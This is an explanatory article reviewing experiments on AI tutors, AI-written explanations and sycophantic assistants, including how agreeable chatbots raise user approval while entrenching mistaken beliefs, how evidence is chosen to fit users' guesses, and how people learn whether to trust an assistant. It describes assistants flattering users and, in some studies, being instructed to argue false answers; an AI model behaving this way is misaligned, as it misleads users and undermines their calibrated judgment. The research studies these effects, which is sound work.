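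Learners can feel that they understand even when the explanation is wrong. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer cite research in which videos that presented common misconceptions as correct physics produced a strong sense of understanding. They also report that clicks and likes on video platforms do not match the quality of the explanations as judged by objective criteria.

### What AI explanations do to felt understanding

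In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested AI explanations on 128 people for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* Participants saw charts that show why a machine-learning model made a prediction, for example by highlighting the part of a circuit board that led it to report a defect. Everyone saw seven such charts with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. Each time, they rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the prediction.

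The explanations raised average felt understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in felt understanding. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models better, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding. Participants rated a statement about how something works, the kind of knowledge that Rozenblit and Keil found people overestimate most.

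Some details of the experiment call for caution. The explanations had six parts, but people spent only about 5% longer on each page when they had one, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the explanations, or the explanations may have saved them time interpreting the chart. In an earlier sample of 63 people, explanations by GPT-4o, a much older model, raised felt understanding by 0.43 points, at least as much as the newer model's did. People who seldom used tools of this kind gained the most, and they would also find it hardest to notice a mistake in an explanation.

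### Comparing designs for AI tutors

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) included a test. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers assigned 85 people, mostly current students at European universities, to one of four chatbots, all using the same language model. The standard chatbot gave a single comprehensive answer, as ChatGPT typically would. The self-explanation tutor answered, then asked, "Explain what you understood from my response", and corrected the student if necessary. The contrast tutor added counterarguments and follow-up questions to its answers. The hints tutor guided students toward the next step and withheld the solution, even when asked for it, unless they pressed a button.

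Each participant had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins on a balance scale. After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded using a fixed marking scheme. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each tutor's participants scored than those who used the standard chatbot.

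| Tutor | Advantage in learning the concept (*d*) | Advantage in solving the puzzle (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Contrast | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Hints | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Only the hints tutor's advantage over the standard chatbot on the puzzle, 1.14 standard deviations, was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student with the hints tutor would outscore a random student with the standard chatbot about 79% of the time. Grades on the concept did not differ significantly among the four groups.

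Students with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average, but their average grade was 1.90 out of 3. Those with the self-explanation tutor rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On a common scale from 0 to 100, felt understanding exceeded the grade by about 28 points with the standard chatbot and 4 points with the self-explanation tutor. These figures are rough because ratings and grades have no natural common scale. In their discussion, Eleftheriou and colleagues make the gap look larger by comparing the 4.65 rating for the concept with the standard group's grade of 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle.

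Students using the hints tutor sent many more messages during the puzzle than those using the standard chatbot, but did not report a heavier workload. Among students using the standard chatbot, frustration was strongly correlated with time spent on the puzzle (0.80). Among those using the hints tutor, students who interacted more tended to be less frustrated (−0.32), but with only about 21 students in each group, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Students using the contrast tutor reported the highest mental demand and the lowest frustration. One user of the standard chatbot said in an interview that it simplifies things, so "you don't use that much brain cells".

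Participants also rated their trust in the chatbot and their experience with it, and neither rating differed significantly between the four versions. With 85 participants, the study could have missed modest differences. Still, these ratings would have given a company little reason to prefer the hints tutor, even though its students did much better on the puzzle.

The experiment can't show that hints alone caused the improvement. All three tutors gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and, unlike it, had buttons for making summaries and quizzes. Quizzes improve memory even without hints. Eleftheriou and colleagues also recruited many participants through personal networks. They tested participants immediately, so the results do not show what students remembered a week later.

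In a larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as a mathematics practice aid with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with an ordinary chat interface solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it, and they did not think they had learned less. A version that gave teacher-written hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm on the exam.

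### How students use AI tutors in real courses

Students in an experiment use the tutor they are given, but in a real course they can ignore its hints or get the answer elsewhere. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) studies this behaviour in 500 conversations between university students and AI systems. It also reviews ten recent computational linguistics papers that tested AI teaching tools on real students, and finds that nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of learning.

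Kobler and colleagues used GPT-5 to score each conversation and checked its scores against human ratings. About two-thirds of conversations with tutors that teachers had designed to guide students were mainly attempts to get answers, and about 16% were exploratory. In a computer science course where students could use an AI assistant for all their coursework, 92% were attempts to get answers and 2% were exploratory. Conversations with the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher on engagement, based on features such as the number of turns and follow-up questions. The courses and assignments also differed, so the restrictions may not explain all of these differences.

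Students in the same biochemistry course used two tutors. The first would give an answer if pressed, and its conversations averaged 9 messages. The second, used later in the semester, replied only with guiding questions until students showed that they understood, and its conversations averaged 14.5 messages. Students resisted the second tutor's guidance about twice as much. The stricter tutor would look more engaging on a dashboard that counted messages, though some of the extra messages probably came from students trying to get past the questions. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more messages with the hints tutor went along with better results.

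Kobler and colleagues also applied their measures to 100 conversations in which students learning to write in English had rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT's replies. The ratings were unrelated to whether the student was exploring a subject or seeking answers (correlation −0.02). Kobler and colleagues had no test scores, so these results don't show how much anyone learned. A student who asks for a worked answer and studies it carefully may learn a good deal.

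The paper's automated measures were also sometimes wrong. In one course built around past exam questions, the software classified 72% of conversations as dependent on assignments, while human raters found signs of this in only 7%. According to the paper's abstract, students ask for solutions to assignment questions word for word, but the human raters found no such dependence in 81% of the conversations they checked.

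Students used the optional tutors most heavily around exams, and one biochemistry tutor got almost 60% of its semester's use in a single exam week. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that students will abandon a tutor that makes them feel slower or less capable, and a student with an exam the next morning has a strong reason to choose an assistant that gives her the answer.

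## Experiments with agreeing and disagreeing assistants

An assistant can also win approval by taking the user's side. To study how this affects people, researchers write two or more sets of hidden instructions for the same language model, one of which tells it to agree with users. They randomly assign people to a version and record how people rate it and what they believe, decide or produce afterward.

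### Agreement, validation and warmth

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviors. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he skipped his sister's birthday after a quarrel, and asks whether that was reasonable. The assistant agrees with him if it says that it was. It validates him if it approves of him, his feelings or his choices, for example by telling him that anyone would have been hurt. It is warm if it is friendly, which it can be while telling him to apologize. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, point out that validation can even contradict what the user says. If the man writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects his claim but still approves of him.

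An assistant can also favor a user without stating any opinion, by mentioning the reasons on his side and leaving out the others.

These behaviors do not always go together. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of an assistant on thousands of requests for advice and statements of opinion: the accuracy-first assistant, the model without special instructions (the default), a mildly sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. The mild and strong versions both validated users in about 94% of replies, but the strong version accepted users' assumptions without question in 72%, compared with 59% for the mild one. Naveed and Fain also described 1,591 disputes to each version twice, once from each party's perspective. The strong version told both parties that they were not at fault in 63% of the disputes, the mild version in 41%, the default in 25% and the accuracy-first version in 19%.

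### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often existing assistants side with people who are probably in the wrong. They collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a dispute and readers voted that the writer was at fault. On average, eleven leading AI models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that sided with either them or the forum. The second repeated the first with 801 people but told some that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a live assistant for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales with the agreeing version than with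 the disagreeing one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologize or make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply from "human" or "AI" | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

These differences are all statistically significant, and people also trusted the agreeing version more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. A company that chose between the versions by ratings or by users' intention to return would have chosen the one that made people surer of a position most outsiders had rejected.

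In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm, like a close friend's, and half sounded like a machine. The difference in tone had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. People who thought a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than it did the others.

It is harder to say how much of the effect was harmful. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, though it is only a vote among strangers. The live chats had no such standard, and some participants had probably behaved well. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the disagreeing assistant in these chats was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment compared an assistant that always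 approved with one that always condemned, so it cannot show how much each one influenced people. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version by having a model remove approving language from its own replies. All their versions had the same instructions on tone. In a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the condemning assistant, although the two teams asked people different questions.

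Ibrahim and colleagues also examined what people liked about the sycophantic version. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version received higher ratings for understanding and care (*d* = 0.54) and for recognizing people's strengths (*d* = 0.73), but about the same ratings for practical advice and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07). In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

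Many of these users seem to have known what they were choosing, which strengthens the objection that overruling them is paternalistic. Cheng and colleagues' participants may have been less aware, since they described the assistant as objective about as often when it approved of everything as when it condemned everything.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people, covering four topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants recorded how strongly they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot. Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme, made them more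 certain of their views, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. People also rated the agreeing chatbot's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the agreeing chatbot because it validated them.

Opinions on gun control can't be checked against a known correct answer, so these experiments cannot show that people's opinions got worse. But someone who becomes more certain because a chatbot agreed with her has probably become less well calibrated.

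Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman is trying to work out a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. She thinks it equally likely that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and that it is "any even numbers". The second is correct, but suppose that one in ten random examples of it also happens to go up by two. She guesses the first rule, and an agreeing assistant picks an example that fits her guess, such as 8-10-12. By Bayes' rule, the probability she should now give to her guess is:

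(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

After a second example of the same kind, it is 0.99. Her only mistake is assuming that the assistant picked the examples without regard to her guess. If it had done so, the first example would have proved her wrong nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general result about this kind of assistant. Let *h* be any possible rule, *d*₀ the evidence people start with, and *d*₁ an example that the assistant picks to fit each person's guess. If people guess each rule as often as their beliefs warrant, then, averaged over everyone:

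E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The example doesn't change people's average belief in each rule. In the case above, half of the people guess the first rule and end up 91% sure of it. Of the half who guess the second, one in ten see an example that goes up by two and end up 91% sure of the first rule, while the rest rule out the first rule. The average belief in the first rule is still 50%. As the examples continue, individuals become surer of their first guess, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

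Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them a new example. When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the default model chose them. The default did about as badly as a version instructed to pick examples that fit people's guesses (8.4%). A version instructed to praise people and validate their thinking, with no instructions about examples, reached 11.8%. The default's choice of examples was therefore enough to mislead people without extra flattery.

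People who used the default became 5 points more confident between the first and last rounds, even though 94% of their final guesses were wrong. Those who saw random examples became 57 points less confident. Most of them also failed to find the rule, but they learned that they did not know it.

Batista and Griffiths did not ask people how much they liked the assistant, but 16% of those who saw random examples left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. A company that judged the versions by how many users stayed to the end would have ranked the most informative one last. The people who stayed may have been better at the puzzle, which would inflate the discovery rate for random examples. But even if everyone who left would have failed, the random examples would still have led to several times as many discoveries as the default.

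### Novices with mistaken ideas

A real task offers more evidence than a number puzzle, because people can try out the advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used an agreeing chatbot for one program and a correcting chatbot for the other. Both chatbots received a note about what the student had misunderstood, but the agreeing one was instructed to support the student's ideas anyway. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero.

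Students also rated twelve statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot moved their ratings toward the right answer, especially on statements they had first got wrong, while the agreeing chatbot made no significant difference. The number of statements on which students leaned the right way did not differ significantly, so the benefit was mainly better calibration.

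Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. When asked more specific questions, however, students said that the correcting chatbot did more to help them consider alternative ideas and that their programs had improved more with it. Some students who noticed a difference in the replies attributed it to how they had asked their questions. One student rejected a correct warning that their program was fitting its training examples too closely, and rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

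With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed modest differences in ratings. The correcting chatbot also had an advantage, because the notes on students' misunderstandings came from a model that had seen the solutions. An ordinary assistant often won't detect the user's mistakes, so asking it to be less agreeable would probably help less.

### The cost of putting accuracy first

Naveed and Fain measured how much approval an accuracy-first assistant loses. They ran all four versions of their assistant on GPT-5.4-mini and tested them on TruthfulQA questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a different answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still correct on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and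 54%. The instructions changed how the model responded to disagreement but left its knowledge about the same.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than the default on satisfaction, 0.78 lower on respect and 0.52 lower on trust. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. That could be an improvement if they had been overconfident, but there is no way to check this on contested policy questions.

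In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one version of the assistant. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version people had used. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, with no detectable difference between versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default. Engagement, measured by the number of messages people exchanged with the assistant, did not differ significantly between versions in either experiment.

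The accuracy-first version therefore lost approval without any measurable gain for its users. Accuracy could still benefit users, because the accuracy scores come from tests with a simulated user, and few people writing about headphones are likely to insist on a false claim. Naveed and Fain's results show that an assistant that holds firm under pressure can be less popular than one that gives way, but not how people would rate it if it had saved them from an error.

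Their design also does not separate agreement from tone, since the instructions changed both. Other experiments give some evidence that agreement itself wins approval when people are discussing their own lives. The friendly wording that Cheng and colleagues tested did not significantly raise people's ratings of quality or their intention to return, and Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic version was popular even though every version had the same instructions on tone. But Bo and colleagues' correcting chatbot opened one correction by calling the student's suggestion a great idea, and students liked that chatbot about as much as the agreeing one. Polite correction may reduce approval only slightly on a technical problem, but more when the subject is the user's own conduct.

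### An agreeable assistant that improved decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agreeable assistants do little harm. The researchers recruited about 1,500 people and used 30 decision problems from an earlier study, so that they could not pick problems that favored a particular result. Some problems had correct answers, such as estimating a person's tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most involved real payments.

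Each person worked on ten of the problems and started each one by saying which way she was leaning. About a third of the time, she then decided alone. Otherwise, she first talked for a few minutes to an ordinary assistant or to a version with an extra instruction to help her feel confident in her initial leaning. Both assistants used either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measures. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way they were leaning. To see whether it pushed people further in that direction, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had leaned toward a higher number with those of people who had leaned toward a lower one. Entrenchment would have widened the gap between the two groups, but the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People leaning high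 ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower than if they had decided alone, and people leaning low ended up 0.10 higher.

Some people's first thoughts are right, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. But on the seven problems that Conlon and Schwardmann classed as objective, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary assistant, and people became more certain of their answers. Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap.

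The extra instruction raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and almost all of the effect on the gap disappeared. People's certainty rose by more than with the ordinary assistant and their errors fell by less, though the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. On five-point scales, people rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Ratings in this comparison favored the version that served people better, but the differences were tiny. On the usefulness scale, people's preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o was nearly three times as large.

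Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary assistant helped because it still told people things they had overlooked. Someone leaning toward a choice has probably already thought of reasons for it, so the 38% of considerations on the other side may have carried more weight. People may also discount praise from a chatbot, as an employer discounts good grades from a school that gives them to everyone. The flattery does not seem to have worked by making people doubt themselves, because more flattery moved them less from their first thoughts. Extra thinking time probably does not explain the effect either, since it was no larger on problems that people took longer to think about.

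### Why the results differ

The experiments test different things and compare the agreeable assistant with different alternatives. The table lists those that measured both approval and some effect on people.

| Experiment | Less agreeable alternative | Approval of the more agreeable version | Effect of the more agreeable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Assistant that disapproved of the user's actions | Higher | People surer that they were right, less willing to make amends |
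| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral assistant | Higher | No more blame for the other person |
| Bo and colleagues | Assistant that corrected misunderstandings | About equal | Much worse results on the task |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first assistant | Higher | No detectable difference in writing |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary assistant | Slightly lower | Smaller improvement in decisions |

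Conlon and Schwardmann's most favorable finding compares an ordinary assistant with no assistant. That comparison helps someone deciding whether to ask an AI for advice, but a developer deciding which version to release needs to compare versions, because an agreeable assistant can be better than none and still worse than a candid one. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Cheng and colleagues did not compare the AI with deciding alone, and that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, only of some versions with explicit instructions to agree or disagree. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own study, adding sycophancy kept people closer to their first thoughts, which in that respect matches the other studies.

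The outcome depends on how much new information the assistant gives people. A flattering assistant that can explain a tax table may still reduce errors. In the number puzzle, the examples were the only new evidence, so nothing offset the bias in choosing them. Bo and colleagues' agreeing chatbot was instructed to support ideas despite having information that they were wrong. Most everyday questions probably fall between the tax problem and the puzzle.

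The effect of sycophancy may also depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their views of each problem a minute earlier, and many could earn money by getting it right. People who have quarreled with a sister or hold a firm opinion on gun control have more to lose by changing their minds. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image. They found no significant difference between moral problems and others, but their moral problems were mostly about small sums of money and hypothetical policies.

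### Whether approval levels off

The results for approval are also consistent with each other if people like agreement only up to a point. In three comparisons, the less popular assistant agreed with people less than a typical assistant does. Cheng and colleagues' agreeing assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and people preferred it to one that condemned those actions. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic version beat a neutral one that used less approving language than an ordinary model. Naveed and Fain's default beat their accuracy-first version.

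Making assistants more sycophantic than usual does not seem to improve users' ratings. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on satisfaction, respect or trust, and Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 models raised more considerations for the user's side than against it, and the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024.

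The evidence for this is still thin. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in the policy discussions, so they could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a point. Their default version already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a higher score. Conlon and Schwardmann's scores averaged about 3.5, so lack of room on the scale cannot explain their result, but their sycophantic version had a blunt instruction and usually replied in about two sentences. A model that had learned subtler flattery might do better. People may also prefer more agreement about personal troubles than about tax estimates. These experiments lasted only minutes, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic assistant over three weeks.

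If approval does level off, ratings will not push developers toward more and more flattery. They will still discourage developers from making an assistant less agreeable than the current default, which may be agreeable partly because of preference data. Replacing Naveed and Fain's default with their accuracy-first version would raise accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points and lower satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point. A company that tested the change on its users would probably reject it.

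## Experiments on whether repeated use teaches people whom to trust

A company that turned down the accuracy-first assistant after a short test might later learn that it had chosen badly, because people who act on wrong answers may notice and switch to a competitor. Retention over months would then be higher for the more accurate assistant, even if first impressions favored the more agreeable one. OpenAI relies on a version of this argument when it predicts that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will subscribe "for the long haul".

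Repeated use can teach people whom to trust only if an assistant's errors become visible, users trace them to the assistant, and both happen soon enough to affect whether they come back. A recipe that leaves bread raw in the middle meets all three conditions, but many other wrong answers do not. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that historical and political questions may never get a decisive answer.

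A user may also see the error and rely on the AI as much as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which covers how people revise their beliefs about an AI, notes that feedback may not change a person's belief, may change it too little, or may change it without changing how much they rely on the AI.

### Five conversations with one assistant

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether people learn how reliable an assistant is. In the first, 123 students at an American university answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They told students only that the adviser might not always be correct.

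The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In every group it agreed with the student's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. After each conversation, students answered again and learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

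The second experiment was the same, except that students never learned the correct answers. The third, with 420 students, randomly assigned who received feedback. To make persuasion harder, its last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk her out of a correct belief. The fourth used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

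| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question the student was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: same question | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: question the person was sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

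People relied much less on an assistant that had misled them when they received feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on their reliance. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people trusted the worse assistant more.

Even with feedback, students who were unsure of their own answer followed the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that a student would have switched anyway as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. This came to about 40% for the unsure students, so the assistant still had some influence after feedback had exposed four of its errors.

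Learning to trust a reliable assistant also has a drawback. The 67% in the third experiment are students who gave up a correct answer because an assistant with a perfect record argued against it. Someone who relies on an assistant that is nearly always right will probably do better overall but will be less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

### Noticing an error without losing trust

Students without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, 83% adopted its answer if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They felt confident about these questions, and some evidently stuck to what they knew. But resisting a false claim did not make them warier of the assistant in the last conversation. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

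Students' ratings were slightly more sensitive to the assistant's accuracy than their behavior was. On a 1-to-7 scale of how often the assistant had said incorrect things, they gave the always-right version an average of 3.0 and the always-wrong version 4.0. Students who received feedback rated the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still took its advice on the last question. A company that tracked only continued use of its assistant would miss doubts that a survey could detect.

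People seem to start with high trust in AI and lose it when they learn about errors. In the fourth experiment, some people were advised by another participant, whom the researchers told which side to take. In the first conversation in which the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of people with an AI adviser adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human adviser. Across all conversations, the figures were 83% and 65%. A perfect record made the AI more persuasive than a mixed one, but the difference for human advisers (51% against 45%) was not significant. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and human advisers often invented facts even when defending the correct answer, so their good records may not have made up for poor explanations.

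These experiments probably make learning look harder than it is in some ways and easier in others. Students had no money at stake, and a real assistant does not defend an assigned answer. But real feedback is seldom as clear as a message giving the correct answer after every conversation, and a commercial assistant that is wrong one time in twenty would be much harder to detect than one that is always wrong. The first three experiments used students from one university, and every experiment consisted of five short conversations in a single session rather than months of use.

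Little research shows what people could learn under better conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which showed participants how their decisions turned out. Its own meta-analysis found that people and AI did better together when people received both feedback and explanations from the AI. The estimated effect was 0.60 standard deviations, but the range of uncertainty reached down to zero.

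### Which adviser people go back to

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not leave, so the results show how much people rely on an assistant, not whether they return to it. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) came closer to studying retention in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. Across nine experiments with 360 people, participants first worked with two computerized advisers in turn, then chose which one to consult on each new question. They judged which of two boxes contained more dots or estimated the dates of historical events.

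When participants received feedback and had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, their preferences varied widely. They could still tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they also favored advisers who agreed with them.

Relying on agreement is not foolish, because two people who are both usually right will often agree. Suppose a person is right with probability *a*, her adviser with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. On a two-choice question, they agree with probability:

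ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A user who is right 71% of the time, as participants were on the dots task, will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on about 67% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on about 54%. Agreement can therefore help her identify the better adviser. But an adviser who repeats her opinion agrees with her every time and is right only 71% of the time, so judging by agreement would rank it above the adviser who is right 90% of the time. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' students learned nothing without feedback, since every assistant agreed with them equally often. A sycophantic assistant creates the opposite problem, because its agreement looks like evidence of accuracy.

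### Weeks of use

If people gradually saw through flattery, its appeal should fade. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant in twelve sessions over three weeks, and a fourth group had no assistant. Most dilemmas involved something the user might be unwise to do, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

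Throughout the study, people using the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did and were more inclined to act on the advice. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three assistants, but this is weak evidence about whether people would return voluntarily, because the researchers paid a bonus to those who completed every session.

The sycophantic version also seems to have made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated their satisfaction 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with other people. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that easy understanding from an AI makes human conversation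 seem less rewarding by comparison. The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered it as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication. The sycophantic version did not make people more intellectually humble or better understood by others, but it did make them more inclined to turn to the assistant for advice, almost as much as to friends and family.

Appeal and the wish to return can also change in opposite directions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by altering the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. This made it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. A more eager model is warmer but not necessarily sycophantic. In the main experiment, 2,028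 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful. Yet these versions left people more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future and sadder when conversations ended, and the effect on sadness grew over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For 45% of participants, liking and attachment rose together, so their return would have been a fair sign that they enjoyed the assistant. But 23% became more attached while liking it less. Here, a later rating would have been more informative than an early rating or a count of return visits.

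### Long-run experiments at Google

Advertising provides better evidence for the long-run argument. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether users learn from the quality of the ads they see. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but if the ads are poor, people may learn to ignore them, which the researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can have the reverse effect.

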